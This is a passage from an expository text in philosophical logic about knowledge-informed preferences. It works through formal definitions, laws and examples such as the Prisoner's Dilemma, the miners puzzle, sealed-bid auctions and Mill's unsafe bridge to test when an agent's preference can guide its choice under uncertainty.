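The athlete regrets missing the gold, and the fox no longer regrets missing the grapes. Liu uses "at least as good" instead of "better", but this would let someone regret missing an outcome that is no better than the one she got. The formula applies only if the model keeps the worlds where the athlete wins gold, so instead of deleting them, we can treat them as worlds he can now tell apart from the actual one. His cell is the same either way, so his knowledge-informed preferences between factual statements are too.

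### When one option is impossible

Naumov and Ovchinnikova call their second example of an adaptive preference more controversial. Once Alex learns that he has a terminal disease, he prefers dying to staying alive. He has ruled out every world where he stays alive, so there are no pairs of worlds to compare and the preference holds vacuously.

For the same reason, he also prefers staying alive to dying. The silver medal example is different because, after losing the gold, the athlete might still get silver or nothing, and he ranks one above the other. The patient has only one possibility left, so we can't infer his attitude to death from his preference for dying. Someone who heard only that he "prefers dying to staying alive" would conclude, without justification, that he had accepted or even welcomed his death.

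We can repair the definition with the extra requirement mentioned earlier, that both options are possible for all the agent knows:

φ ▷⁺ ψ means (φ ▷ ψ) ∧ ¬K¬φ ∧ ¬K¬ψ.

The patient now has no preference between dying and staying alive. He may still prefer living two more years to living two more months, if he doesn't know which he will get.

The requirement has to cover both options. If we required only the preferred option to be possible, as Halpern's rule does, the patient would lose his preference for staying alive over dying, because only dying is possible. He would keep the more disturbing preference, for dying over staying alive.

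The repair changes several of the laws:

| Law | For ▷ | For ▷⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry: an agent that prefers φ to ψ does not prefer ψ to φ | Fails if the agent knows that φ or ψ is false | Holds |
| Transitivity | Holds if the middle statement is possible | Holds |
| Introspection | Holds | Holds |
| Monotonicity | Holds | Holds if the stronger statement is possible |
| Persistence for factual statements | Holds | Holds if the news leaves both options possible |

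The asymmetry and transitivity of ▷⁺ follow from laws we have already proved for ▷. Under ▷, an agent can prefer each of two statements to the other only if it knows that one of them is false, and ▷⁺ excludes such cases.

Transitivity holds for ▷⁺ without a separate condition that the middle statement is possible, because ▷⁺ already includes that condition. Suppose that φ ▷⁺ ψ and ψ ▷⁺ χ. Then ψ is possible, so φ ▷ χ follows by transitivity under ▷. Since φ and χ are also possible, φ ▷⁺ χ.

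Introspection survives because an agent that doesn't know φ to be false knows that it doesn't know this.

Monotonicity fails when the stronger statement is impossible. For example, if Alex knows he is healthy, he no longer prefers buying apples and having cancer to buying a cantaloupe. Losing this preference matters little, since it looked absurd anyway, but we must now check that a statement is possible before replacing a weaker one with it.

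Persistence fails in a similar way. Before the result, the athlete prefers gold to silver. After he learns that he has lost the gold, he no longer has this preference under ▷⁺, because gold is impossible. But learning a fact still cannot reverse a preference. If the athlete came to prefer silver to gold, both would have to be possible. His preference for gold over silver would then persist, and asymmetry rules out holding both preferences.

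The repair also means that knowledge can no longer be defined from preference. Our earlier definition relied on vacuous preferences, and no other definition can replace it. An agent that leaves all worlds unranked has no preferences under ▷⁺, whatever its cell contains. Statements built from ▷⁺ alone therefore cannot distinguish a cell with a single p-world, where the agent knows p, from a cell with one p-world and one ¬p-world, where it does not.

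If we keep K in the language, we can translate every statement about ▷ into one about ▷⁺ and back, because φ ▷ ψ is equivalent to (φ ▷⁺ ψ) ∨ K¬φ ∨ K¬ψ. The completeness theorem therefore carries over.

Oddly, an agent that knows everything has no preferences under the repaired definition, ▷⁺. Its cell contains only the actual world, so two different outcomes are never both possible. Once Alex has read every price tag and is walking home with his apples, he no longer prefers buying apples to buying bananas. The original definition is no better, since it implies that he prefers each to the other.

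Lang and van der Torre propose a principle under which someone who wants to be wealthy should not stop wanting it when she learns that she is wealthy. According to the encyclopedia, the principle is debatable because in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory the desire may no longer apply once she is wealthy. If we read "she wants to be wealthy" as a preference for being wealthy over not being wealthy, the principle holds for ▷, but only because the preference becomes vacuous once she learns that she is wealthy. It fails for ▷⁺, which treats preferences as about questions that are still open for the agent.

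The patient, too, would surely rather live, but neither ▷ nor ▷⁺ can express this, because both compare only worlds in his cell, and he lives in none of them. The formula for regret can express it because it refers to better worlds that he has already ruled out.

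## Choice under uncertainty: what the definition leaves undecided

Alex can read the price tags before he chooses a fruit, but people have to make many choices before they know the relevant facts. They can still make some of these choices sensibly, and we can test ▷ on cases where the sensible choice seems clear.

When an agent can rank all the worlds in a finite cell, perhaps with ties, φ ▷ ψ requires the worst φ-world to rank above the best ψ-world. If some worlds are incomparable, there may be several lowest φ-worlds (those with no φ-world below them) and several highest ψ-worlds (those with no ψ-world above them). Each lowest φ-world must then rank above each highest ψ-world, and it follows by transitivity that every φ-world ranks above every ψ-world.

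### The sure-thing principle

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage described a businessman considering buying a property. The outcome of the next presidential election affects how attractive the purchase is. He would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and also if he knew the Republican would. Savage concluded that the businessman should buy without knowing who will win. This is the *sure-thing principle*: if an agent would prefer one option whichever way an open question turned out, it should prefer that option now.

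We can give the four possible outcomes numbers, where a higher number is better and only the order matters for now:

| | Democrat wins | Republican wins |
|---|---|---|
| He buys | 5 | 2 |
| He refrains | 4 | 1 |

The businessman knows neither the result nor what he will do, so all four worlds are in his cell. "He buys" ▷ "he refrains" is false, because buying when the Republican wins (2) ranks below refraining when the Democrat wins (4). The reverse is also false, so he prefers neither. Yet he knows that once he learns who has won, he will prefer buying. The sure-thing principle therefore fails for ▷.

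By the monotonicity and disjunction laws, a preference for buying is equivalent to four separate preferences, one for each pair of election results:

| He buys and the winner is | He refrains and the winner is | Values | Is buying better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | Democrat | 5 and 4 | Yes |
| Republican | Republican | 2 and 1 | Yes |
| Democrat | Republican | 5 and 1 | Yes |
| Republican | Democrat | 2 and 4 | No |

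The sure-thing principle depends only on the first two rows. The row that blocks the preference compares buying under one president with not buying under another, and the businessman cannot choose the president. The same kind of comparison blocks the preference of a traveller who likes the coast better in any weather, unless she knows the weather.

### Brittany's choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma

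Naumov and Ovchinnikova illustrate their definition with the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one of their claims about it is wrong. Alex and Brittany each either cooperate or defect. Alex moves first, but Brittany doesn't see his move. If he cooperates and she defects, he spends four years in prison and she is released immediately. If both cooperate, each spends one year in prison. If both defect, each must get more than one year and less than four, or the game would not be a Prisoner's Dilemma. We can take it to be three years. Writing Alex's move first, with c for "cooperates" and d for "defects", we get Brittany's ranking:

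| Rank | World | Brittany's years in prison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | cd | 0 |
| 2 | cc | 1 |
| 3 | dd | 3 |
| 4 | dc | 4 |

Suppose Alex has cooperated and Brittany has not yet moved. Naumov and Ovchinnikova say that Alex prefers "Brittany cooperates" to "Brittany defects". This is correct, because the only worlds he cannot tell apart are cc, where he gets one year in prison, and cd, where he gets four.

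They also say that Brittany, who cannot rule out any of the four worlds, prefers defecting to cooperating. This is false, because it requires both cd and dd to rank above both cc and dc, and dd ranks below cc. It would be false for any other sentence that fits the dilemma, because mutual cooperation is better for both players than mutual defection in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

The claim also contradicts another claim about the same game, that Brittany prefers "Alex knows that he will not be released immediately" to "Alex knows that Brittany will not be released immediately". The first statement is true in cc and cd, since Alex can be released immediately only if he defects. The second is true in dc and dd. This preference therefore requires cc to rank above dd, while the preference for defecting requires dd to rank above cc. No strict ranking can satisfy both, whatever the prison sentence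 for mutual defection. The error is confined to the example and doesn't affect the axioms or the completeness proof.

What is true is that Brittany does better by defecting whichever move Alex has made. Game theorists say that defecting *strictly dominates* cooperating. Let α be "Alex cooperates" and δ "Brittany defects". We can express dominance with two preferences:

((δ ∧ α) ▷ (¬δ ∧ α)) ∧ ((δ ∧ ¬α) ▷ (¬δ ∧ ¬α)).

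The first part compares cd with cc, and the second compares dd with dc. Both are true, and Brittany knows this because they depend only on her cell and her ranking.

In Alex and Brittany's earlier choice between the opera and football, each would rather go with the other than alone. If Brittany doesn't know where Alex is going, she doesn't prefer the opera to football under ▷, as Naumov and Ovchinnikova correctly say. If she sees him choose the opera, only two worlds remain in her cell, and she prefers the opera. If she sees him choose football, she prefers football. So she has no dominant move in this game, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A single ▷ gives her no preference in either game, but the formula with two preferences distinguishes the two games.

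### Holding unknown matters fixed

We can do the same for any finite list of matters the agent doesn't know about. Let χ₁, …, χₙ be statements about those matters. Each combination of their truth values is a *case*. The agent prefers φ to ψ *with these matters held fixed* if (φ ∧ s) ▷ (ψ ∧ s) is true for every case s. This is von Wright's amplification applied inside the information cell.

*A Qualitative Theory of Cognitive Attitudes and their Change* (Lorini, 2021) uses the same device to define a player's best response by including the other players' moves in both of the statements it compares.

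Holding matters fixed also lets us compare two fruits only when both are on sale or neither is, as some people would. Naumov and Ovchinnikova concede that ▷ does not model this reading, but a conjunction of two ▷ statements does. Under this reading, when Alex is outside the store, he prefers apples to bananas but not cantaloupes to apples, since he ranks cantaloupes above apples only when both are on sale.

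By monotonicity, an agent that prefers φ to ψ under ▷ also prefers φ to ψ with any matters held fixed. Fixing more matters leaves fewer pairs to compare, so the agent can only gain preferences, though some of them may be vacuous. Transitivity needs a stronger condition than before, that the middle statement be possible in every case where the other two are, not just somewhere in the cell.

We still have to decide which matters to hold fixed. For example, a student hasn't decided whether to revise for an exam. She would rather pass than fail, but either way she would rather not have spent the time revising. If we hold the result fixed, she prefers not revising. But this is a bad reason not to revise, because revising may affect whether she passes.

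The student, the businessman and Brittany all have the same ranking:

| Rank | Businessman | Brittany | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Buys, Democrat wins | Defects, Alex cooperates | Doesn't revise, passes |
| 2 | Refrains, Democrat wins | Cooperates, Alex cooperates | Revises, passes |
| 3 | Buys, Republican wins | Defects, Alex defects | Doesn't revise, fails |
| 4 | Refrains, Republican wins | Cooperates, Alex defects | Revises, fails |

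In each column, all four worlds are in the agent's cell, so the three models differ only in the names of the worlds. Yet the businessman has good reason to buy, and the student may have good reason to revise. No rule that uses only the cell and the ranking can give both results. The cases differ because revising affects the exam result but buying a property doesn't affect the election, and the model doesn't represent what affects what.

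The grocery receipt raised the same problem for von Wright. Comparing all the worlds in the cell avoided it, but when an agent has to reason about facts it doesn't know, we again need a list of matters to hold fixed.

If the student knows that she will pass if and only if she revises, only the second and third worlds remain in her cell. Under ▷, she then prefers revising. If the result is held fixed, she vacuously prefers not revising, because her cell contains no two worlds with the same result to compare.

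The same thing can happen to Brittany, with a more controversial result. Suppose she knows that Alex thinks exactly as she does and has therefore made the move she is about to make. Only cc and dd remain, so under ▷ she prefers to cooperate and get one year in prison instead of three. Decision theorists disagree about such cases. Some say she should still defect, because Alex has already moved and nothing she does can change his move. Others say she should cooperate, because if she does, she can be sure that he has too. ▷ gives the same answer as the second group, because it depends on what she knows about which moves can occur together, not on whether one causes the other.

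Lorini rules out this situation by assumption. In his models of games, if an agent considers it possible for each player to make a certain move, it also considers it possible for all of them to make those moves together. Brittany's cell therefore couldn't consist of just cc and dd. The assumption is reasonable for players who choose separately, but it wouldn't help the student, because all four of her worlds are possible and she needs to know how much revising improves her chances.

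### Obvious dominance

The economist Shengwu Li introduced a test much like ▷ in *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017). A strategy is *obviously dominant* if, whenever it first departs from an alternative, its worst possible outcome is at least as good as the alternative's best.

A sealed-bid auction shows how obvious dominance differs from ordinary dominance. Suppose an item is worth 10 to a bidder, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding 10 is dominant because no other bid does better, whatever the others bid. But it isn't obviously dominant, because she may lose and gain nothing if she bids 10, while she may win and pay almost nothing if she bids 8. To see that bidding 10 is best, she has to compare the two bids while holding the other bids fixed.

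In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Suppose the price has reached 7 and a bidder values the item at 10. If she leaves now, she gains nothing. If she plans to stay until the price reaches 10, she still gains nothing at worst, so staying is obviously dominant. In Li's laboratory experiment, people played their dominant strategy more often when it was obviously dominant.

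The ▷ test is slightly stricter than Li's. The bidder does not prefer staying to leaving under ▷, because she might stay and gain nothing, which is no better than leaving. If we replaced "better" with "at least as good" in the definition of ▷, the two tests would agree about the bidder. They already agree about Brittany, for whom defecting is dominant but not obviously dominant, because it could bring three years in prison while cooperating could bring as little as one.

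Li shows that obviously dominant strategies are those that people can recognise as dominant even if they cannot reason case by case. This suggests reading ▷ as the preferences of someone who knows what each option might lead to but doesn't compare the options' outcomes circumstance by circumstance. Many shoppers and bidders may be like this.

However, the agents in these models know every logical consequence of what they know. Brittany knows that defecting is better for her whatever Alex has done. If she has no preference between her moves, this cannot be because the reasoning is too hard for her.

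### The miners

Holding matters fixed helps when the same option is best in every case. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane discuss a harder example in *Ifs and Oughts* (2010). Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft the miners are in, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the right shaft, all ten miners survive. If they block the wrong one, all ten drown. If they block neither, the water divides between the shafts and one miner drowns.

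| | Miners in A | Miners in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 saved | 0 saved |
| Block B | 0 saved | 10 saved |
| Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

Most people think that the rescuers should block neither shaft. Under ▷, however, they have no preference between any two of the options. They can't prefer blocking neither to blocking A, because blocking neither saves nine miners and blocking A might save ten, and they can't prefer blocking A to blocking neither, because blocking A might save none. Holding the miners' location fixed doesn't produce a preference either, since blocking A is better than blocking neither if the miners are in A and worse if they are in B.

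Asking what the rescuers would prefer given the facts does not help either. They would prefer to block whichever shaft the miners are in. But given what they know, the sensible choice is to block neither, even though they know that this is second best wherever the miners are.

The rescuers do have one relevant preference under ▷. They prefer "we block the shaft that the miners are in" to "we block neither shaft", because 10 is more than 9. But they can't act on it, because they don't know which shaft the miners are in. ▷ compares statements, and the model doesn't specify which statements an agent can decide to make true.

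If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, the expected number saved is 5 for blocking A, 5 for blocking B and 9 for blocking neither. If p is the probability that they are in A, blocking A saves 10p miners on average, which is more than 9 only if p is above 90%.

Now suppose that blocking neither shaft would save only one miner instead of nine. The miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, so blocking one still saves five on average, and the rescuers should now block one. But their cell and ranking haven't changed. In both versions, saving all ten ranks highest, saving some second, and saving none lowest.

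A rule that uses only the cell and the ranking must therefore give the same result in both versions. If expected numbers of lives are the right guide, a rule that recommends one option will be wrong in at least one version. The best defence of ▷ is that the cell and the ranking alone don't specify the rescuers' problem well enough for it to have an answer.

### Comparing the best or the worst

Other rules, including two that Lorini defines, give a preference in more cases without further information. His *optimistic* rule is the every–some rule inside the cell, with "at least as good" in place of "better", so in a finite cell it compares the best φ-world with the best ψ-world. On his *pessimistic* rule, φ is at least as good as ψ if for every φ-world there is a ψ-world that is no better, so in a finite cell it compares the worst φ-world with the worst ψ-world. He assumes that the agent can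 compare any two worlds in its cell, so both rules rank any two statements.

To apply these rules, we need only the best and worst outcome of each option:

| Agent | Option | Best outcome | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businessman | Buy | 5 | 2 |
| | Refrain | 4 | 1 |
| Brittany | Defect | 0 years | 3 years |
| | Cooperate | 1 year | 4 years |
| Rescuers | Block A or block B | 10 saved | 0 saved |
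| | Block neither | 9 saved | 9 saved |

Under both rules, the businessman prefers buying and Brittany prefers defecting. More generally, suppose that every option is possible in every case and that φ is better than ψ in each case. Then some φ-world in the same case is better than the best ψ-world, and some ψ-world in the same case is worse than the worst φ-world. So the agent prefers φ to ψ under both rules.

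The two rules disagree about the rescuers. The optimistic rule makes them prefer blocking either shaft to blocking neither, even though blocking one could kill all ten miners. The pessimistic rule makes them prefer blocking neither, even if this saved only one miner. The pessimistic rule can also fail to favor an option that is clearly better. If the businessman's outcomes under the Republican were both 1, the rule would make him indifferent, although buying could turn out better and never worse.

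One of Lorini's examples shows that the optimistic rule can work badly when several agents follow it. Two robots or autonomous vehicles meet at a crossroads, and each can continue or stop. If both continue, they collide and both lose time. If only one continues, it loses no time. Each vehicle *strongly desires* not to lose time and not to collide. A strong desire for φ, written φ ▷ ¬φ in our notation, means that the vehicle ranks every world where φ is true above every world where it is false. The two desires are compatible because a vehicle that loses no time hasn't collided.

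Under ▷, neither vehicle prefers continuing to stopping or stopping to continuing. Under the optimistic rule, each prefers to continue, since the best outcome is to continue while the other stops. If both continue, they collide. Under the pessimistic rule, both stop and lose time.

We could also require the two rules to agree. This gives the Egli–Milner rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with the *maximin* principle of making the worst outcome as good as possible. Applied inside the cell, it gives the results we wanted: the businessman prefers buying, Brittany prefers defecting, and the rescuers have no preference between blocking a shaft and blocking neither.

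But the rule doesn't require the preferred option to be better in each case. It makes Alex prefer apples to bananas before he knows their prices, although he would rather have bananas if only bananas are on sale. And since the student has the same ranking as the businessman, the rule makes her prefer not revising, however much revising would help. ▷ gives her no preference, which is better than the wrong one.

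### Comparing the most plausible worlds

Another approach ignores possibilities the agent considers unlikely. Like Liu, Lorini adds a ranking of worlds by plausibility, and an agent believes whatever is true in all the most plausible worlds. A *realistic* preference compares only these most plausible worlds, using either the optimistic or the pessimistic rule. The sushi case seemed to need this kind of comparison.

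If the rescuers consider it more plausible that the miners are in A, they compare only the worlds where the miners are in A. On either version of the rule, they prefer blocking A, because it saves ten miners instead of nine.

Blocking A may be the right choice if the miners are almost certainly there, but the rule recommends it even when the evidence only slightly favours A. With a 60% chance that the miners are in A, blocking A saves six on average and blocking neither saves nine. A ranking by plausibility doesn't record how much more plausible one world is than another, so we can't use it to weigh a small chance of disaster against a likely but minor benefit. Under this rule, someone who believes her house won't burn down would have no reason to buy insurance.

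The vehicles can still collide if each believes that the other will stop, because both then prefer to continue. Lorini proves that if all the agents are rational by one of the two rules, and each has a correct belief about what the others will do, then no agent would do better, in its own assessment, by changing only its own move. The vehicles don't meet the second condition because both beliefs are false.

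The comparison can also fail because of what the agent believes about its own choice. If Brittany already believes that she will defect, she cooperates in none of her most plausible worlds, so there is nothing to compare defecting with. In his crossroads example, Lorini avoids this by considering what the agents believe just before they choose, and by assuming that the moves each agent considers plausible for the other don't depend on its own move.

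### Expected utility within the cell

With probabilities and strengths of preference, we can calculate an expected value for each option from the worlds in the cell. As long as these numbers are the same throughout a cell, the agent still knows which option it prefers. The rescuers then prefer to block neither shaft if doing so saves nine, and to block one if blocking neither saves only one, as they should.

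We can also see exactly what the businessman has to assume. Let p be the probability that the Democrat wins if he buys, and q the probability that the Democrat wins if he refrains. If we now take the numbers in his table to measure how good the outcomes are, the expected values are:

- buying: 5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 3p
- refraining: 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q.

If his purchase doesn't affect the election, p equals q and buying is better by 1. Refraining would be better only if it raised the Democrat's chance of winning by more than 1/3. It is absurd to think one purchase could matter that much to an election, but revising could matter that much to an exam. With the same numbers, the student should revise if doing so raises her chance of passing by more than 1/3.

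The calculation explains why ▷ gives the businessman no preference. When both options are possible, ▷ gives exactly the preferences that hold for all strengths of preference and all probabilities. These include probabilities under which the Republican is sure to win if the businessman buys and the Democrat is sure to win if he refrains, so that buying is worth 2 and refraining is worth 4.

Suppose we allow only probabilities on which each case is equally likely whichever option the agent takes. For simplicity, suppose also that there is one world for each combination of an option and a case. The preferences that hold for all these probabilities, and for all strengths that respect the ranking, are then exactly the preferences with the cases held fixed:

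- If φ is better than ψ in every case, its expected value is higher, because we weight the cases in the same way for both options.
- If φ is not better than ψ in some case, we can put all the probability on that case and choose numbers that don't put φ ahead.

So the businessman and Brittany don't need to know how likely each case is, because they both know that their choices don't affect which case holds. The model leaves out this knowledge. If we add it by holding the election or Alex's move fixed, their preferences follow.

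The rescuers also know that their choice doesn't affect where the miners are, but they still need to know how likely each location is and how losing one miner compares with an even chance of losing ten. Expected utility requires this kind of information for every choice, and people often don't have it. A manager deciding whether to enter a new market may be able to rank the possible results but have no basis for saying that one is three times as likely as another, or twice as good. If she makes up numbers, she will get a preference, but it may depend entirely on those numbers.

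## Predicting, explaining and advising agents

People use an agent's preferences to predict what it will do, to explain what it did and to advise it. They often know facts that the agent doesn't, so they have to decide whether to work out its preferences from its information or from their own.

### Why an agent has to know a preference to follow it

The argument for using the agent's own information has three steps:

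1. An agent can act differently only in situations that it can tell apart.
2. To follow a preference that varies within its information cell, it would have to act differently in situations that it cannot tell apart.
3. So such a preference cannot reliably guide its deliberate choices.

A "situation" here means the circumstances of a choice without the choice itself. Each world in the shop includes a purchase. Alex cannot tell ssra from ssrb, and he buys different fruit in them only because the purchase is part of what makes them different worlds. He still cannot follow the rule "buy bananas if only bananas are on sale, and otherwise apples" before he has seen the prices.

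Game theorists often build the same restriction into their models. *Dealing with imperfect information in Strategy Logic* (2019) describes a *uniform strategy* as one that assigns the same action in situations the player cannot tell apart. *Together We Know How to Achieve* (2017) illustrates the consequences with an agent at a fork who has to go left or right. In one state, the left road leads to prosperity and the right road to death. In another state, which she cannot tell apart from the first, only the right road leads to prosperity. She knows that one of the roads leads there, but she doesn't know how to get there.

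Given the facts, she would prefer the left road in one state and the right road in the other, so she cannot follow this preference. Under ▷, she has no preference between the roads. She knows that she prefers reaching prosperity to dying, but that doesn't help her choose a road. So an agent may know that it has a preference and still be unable to act on it, like the rescuers who would prefer to block whichever shaft the miners are in.

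Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, generalizes the argument to the principle that if a condition is necessary for an action, then knowing that the condition holds is necessary too. Suppose an agent performed the action without knowing that the condition held. Then the condition would be false in some situation that the agent couldn't tell apart from the actual one. The agent could perform the action there too, so the condition wouldn't be necessary.

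One of his examples is a cash machine that must pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. Alice has plenty, but the machine has lost its connection to the bank and doesn't pay her. This is because it cannot distinguish her situation from one in which her account is empty, not because of her actual balance.

The principle also applies to preferences. If Alex takes apples over a cantaloupe only when he would rather have them at the actual prices, then he does so only when he *knows* he would rather have them. Introspection guarantees that he knows any preference he has under ▷. But other rules satisfy introspection too, so the argument supports known preferences in general, not ▷ in particular.

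### Desires that people don't recognise

Suppose a man resents a colleague without realising it and keeps forgetting to pass on her messages. If he didn't resent her, he would pass them on. As far as he can tell, the two situations are the same, yet he acts differently in them. So people can act differently in situations they can't tell apart.

We could defend the claim by adopting Moses's notion of knowledge, but that would make the claim true almost by definition. Moses attributes knowledge to an agent based on the information it can act on, whether or not it is aware of anything. Even a jellyfish that never stings itself "knows", when it stings, that it isn't touching its own body. In this sense, the man can tell the two situations apart, because his resentment affects what he does. But he then "knows" about his resentment without being able to report it or take it into account, so we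 would learn little from the claim about people like Katherine, who wonder what they want.

The claim is better limited to deliberate choice. When the man considers whether to help his colleague, he can weigh only the reasons he is aware of. His resentment may still influence him, but he doesn't follow it the way he follows a decision to help her.

The man's resentment can affect his behaviour without his noticing, because it is a state of the man himself. An unread price tag can't affect Alex this way, since the price of bananas can influence what he buys only if some information about it reaches him. An observer can therefore ignore prices that Alex has no information about when predicting his purchase, but needs to know about the man's unrecognised desire to predict that he will forget.

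### When an unknown preference fits the choice

An agent may do what an unknown preference recommends because a known preference recommends the same thing. Suppose Alex has just entered the store and chooses by expected value. As we saw, he may buy apples even if the chance of a sale is 40% for apples and 60% for bananas.

At the actual prices, he would also rather have apples, unless apples are at the regular price and bananas are on sale. If the two sales are independent, the chance of this is 60% × 60% = 36%. An observer who predicts his purchase from his preference at the actual prices will therefore be right 64% of the time. But Alex isn't following that preference, because he buys apples in the other 36% of cases too. To find out which preference he follows, we have to ask what he would do if the prices he can't see were different.

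The second step of the argument also needs a correction. Suppose the businessman would rather buy the property if the Democrat wins, and doesn't care whether he buys it if the Republican wins. Then he doesn't know whether he has a preference for buying given the actual result. But he can act in accordance with it, whoever wins, by buying.

An unknown preference requires different acts only if it favours one option in some worlds of the cell and a rival option in others. The preference at the fork does this, and so does Alex's preference between apples and bananas before he sees the prices. The businessman's preference does not, but he is still guided by his knowledge that buying is never worse and may be better.

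### Predicting Brittany's evening

An unknown preference can lead an observer to a false prediction in the opera and football example, which game theorists call the Battle of the Sexes. Brittany likes an evening with Alex at the opera best, an evening with him at football second, and an evening apart least. Alex has already chosen the opera, but she doesn't know this.

An observer who has seen Alex buy his opera ticket, and who knows that Brittany wants to be where Alex is, may wrongly predict that she will go to the opera. Suppose an evening with him at the opera is worth 2 to her, an evening with him at football 1, and an evening apart 0. Let p be the probability she gives to his having chosen the opera. Going to the opera then has an expected value of 2p and going to football 1 − p, so the opera is better only if p is above 1/3. If she thinks it 80% likely that he chose football, the opera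 is worth 0.4 and football 0.8, so she goes to football and spends the evening without him.

The observer was right about what the agent would want if she knew where Alex was, but wrong to expect her to act on that preference. An observer who uses ▷ avoids this mistake, because under ▷ the agent has no preference between the two options. But that observer then has no basis for predicting which one she will choose.

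If Brittany learns that Alex has chosen the opera, she prefers the opera under ▷, and an observer who knows her ranking and her information can predict that she will go. The observer doesn't need to know how likely she thought his choice was, or how much more she likes the opera than football. Such predictions also assume that she acts on her preferences. The model doesn't include this assumption, since Alex buys a cantaloupe in ssrc.

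### The unsafe bridge

Advisers have different aims from observers. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines an officer who sees someone starting to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill says, the officer may seize him and pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river.

Suppose the man ranks crossing a safe bridge above staying where he is, and staying above crossing an unsafe bridge. If he can't tell whether the bridge is safe, he has no preference under ▷ between crossing and staying. The officer knows the bridge is unsafe. If we apply the *man's* ranking to the worlds in the *officer's* cell, staying ranks above crossing. Good advice often combines one person's ranking with another's information in this way.

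The man also already prefers "the bridge is unsafe and I stay" to "the bridge is unsafe and I cross". By the reduction law for news, a warning would be enough to make him prefer staying. When there is no time for a warning, the officer brings about what the man would have chosen after hearing it.

This justification depends on how the man ranks the outcomes as well as on the state of the bridge. If he is a stuntman who wants to fall into the river, the same facts give the officer no reason to stop him.

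When there is only a danger of harm, not a certainty, Mill says the officer should warn the man but not stop him by force, unless the man is a child or otherwise unable to judge for himself. The model helps to explain why. If the officer doesn't know whether the bridge will hold, the officer's cell contains worlds where the man crosses safely, and the man's ranking no longer gives a preference for staying. Whether the crossing is worth the risk depends on how likely the bridge is to collapse and how much the man wants to get across, and Mill leaves that judgement to the man.

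### What people would want if they knew more

The economist John Harsanyi based his theory of the general good on informed preferences. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguishes a person's *manifest* preferences, which show in behaviour and may rest on mistakes, from their *true* preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. He held that we should judge what is good for people by their true preferences.

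We can represent full information by leaving the agent's own choice open and holding the other facts fixed, as we did when we worked out which fruit Alex prefers at the actual prices. Careful reasoning makes no difference in the model, because its agents already know every consequence of what they know. If the ranking is fixed, the model cannot represent how someone's wants would change in a calmer state of mind.

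Full information can also remove a desire. Suppose a woman has recorded a football match and is looking forward to watching it. If she had all the facts, she would know the score and would rather go to bed, but sending her to bed would not do her a favour.

Here we have to distinguish holding a fact fixed from telling her that fact. Let each world specify the score, whether anyone tells her the score, and whether she watches. If we hold the actual score fixed, watching is better among the worlds where nobody tells her, and going to bed is better among the worlds where somebody does. The distinction made no difference for Alex, because he doesn't mind knowing what fruit costs.

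The philosopher Peter Railton avoids the problem by asking what a fully informed version of a person would want for the person as she actually is. The informed version of this woman would want her to watch, because she still doesn't know the score.

We also have some reason to respect what people prefer given what they know. They can explain and defend those preferences, and others can fairly hold them responsible for acting on them. We wouldn't blame the rescuers for leaving both shafts open merely because they would have preferred to block one had they known the facts. And an official who overrides people's preferences in favour of what they would want if they knew more can be wrong about the facts, how those people rank the outcomes, or both.

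When there is time to talk, the two approaches rarely conflict, because the adviser can give people the facts and let them choose. Mill's officer has to act for the man only because he can't warn him. So the bridge example supports using an adviser's information when the person can't get it in time, but it is weak support for replacing people's own preferences whenever someone else knows more.

### Knowing what someone else prefers

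With several agents, we put a subscript on K and ▷ to show whose knowledge or preference it is. An agent always knows its own preferences under ▷, but it may not know anyone else's.

In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, once Alex has chosen the opera, he prefers that Brittany go to the opera. If he had chosen football, he would prefer that she go to football. Brittany knows that he wants her to join him, but she doesn't know which of these preferences he has because she doesn't know where he is going. Alex knows that she has no preference between the two, because that is true in all four worlds.

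If Alex tells her "I'd prefer you to go to the opera", she can infer that he has chosen the opera himself, because he would have had a different preference if he had chosen football. Her cell no longer includes the worlds where he goes to football, so she now prefers the opera too. Her preference changes because she has learned where he is going, not because she has adopted his taste.

Agents can also have preferences about what others know. One example is the preference of Brittany's that we used earlier to check what Naumov and Ovchinnikova claim about the Prisoner's Dilemma:

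K_Alex("Alex will not be released immediately") ▷_Brittany K_Alex("Brittany will not be released immediately").

The table shows what Alex knows in each world, with the same prison sentences as before:

| World | Alex's years | Brittany's years | Alex knows he won't be released immediately | Alex knows Brittany won't be released immediately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
| cd | 4 | 0 | Yes | No |
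| dc | 0 | 4 | No | Yes |
| dd | 3 | 3 | No | Yes |

In cc, for instance, Brittany won't be released immediately, but Alex doesn't know this because he can't rule out cd. The formula is true because Brittany spends at most one year in prison in cc and cd, and at least three in dc and dd.

Brittany need not care what Alex knows, even though the formula mentions his knowledge. The statement on the left is true exactly when he cooperates, and the one on the right exactly when he defects. Since ▷ compares only the worlds in which the statements are true, we could replace the formula with "Alex cooperates" ▷_Brittany "Alex defects". To find out whether she cares about his knowledge for its own sake, we would need worlds in which he makes the same move but knows different things, and this model has none.

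### Preferences about knowledge

In a knowledge-informed preference, the agent's knowledge determines which worlds we compare, but the statements themselves need not mention knowledge. In a preference *about* knowledge, someone's knowledge is part of what the agent wants or wants to avoid. A preference can be both, as when Alex, given what he knows, would rather Brittany didn't know what he paid.

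However, an agent cannot have a substantial preference under ▷ about its own present knowledge. Alex either knows the price of bananas in every world of his cell or doesn't know it in any of them, so any preference he has for knowing it over not knowing it is vacuous. We can still represent his curiosity if the worlds describe what happens later, because "Alex reads the price of bananas before he pays" may be true in some worlds of his cell and false in others.

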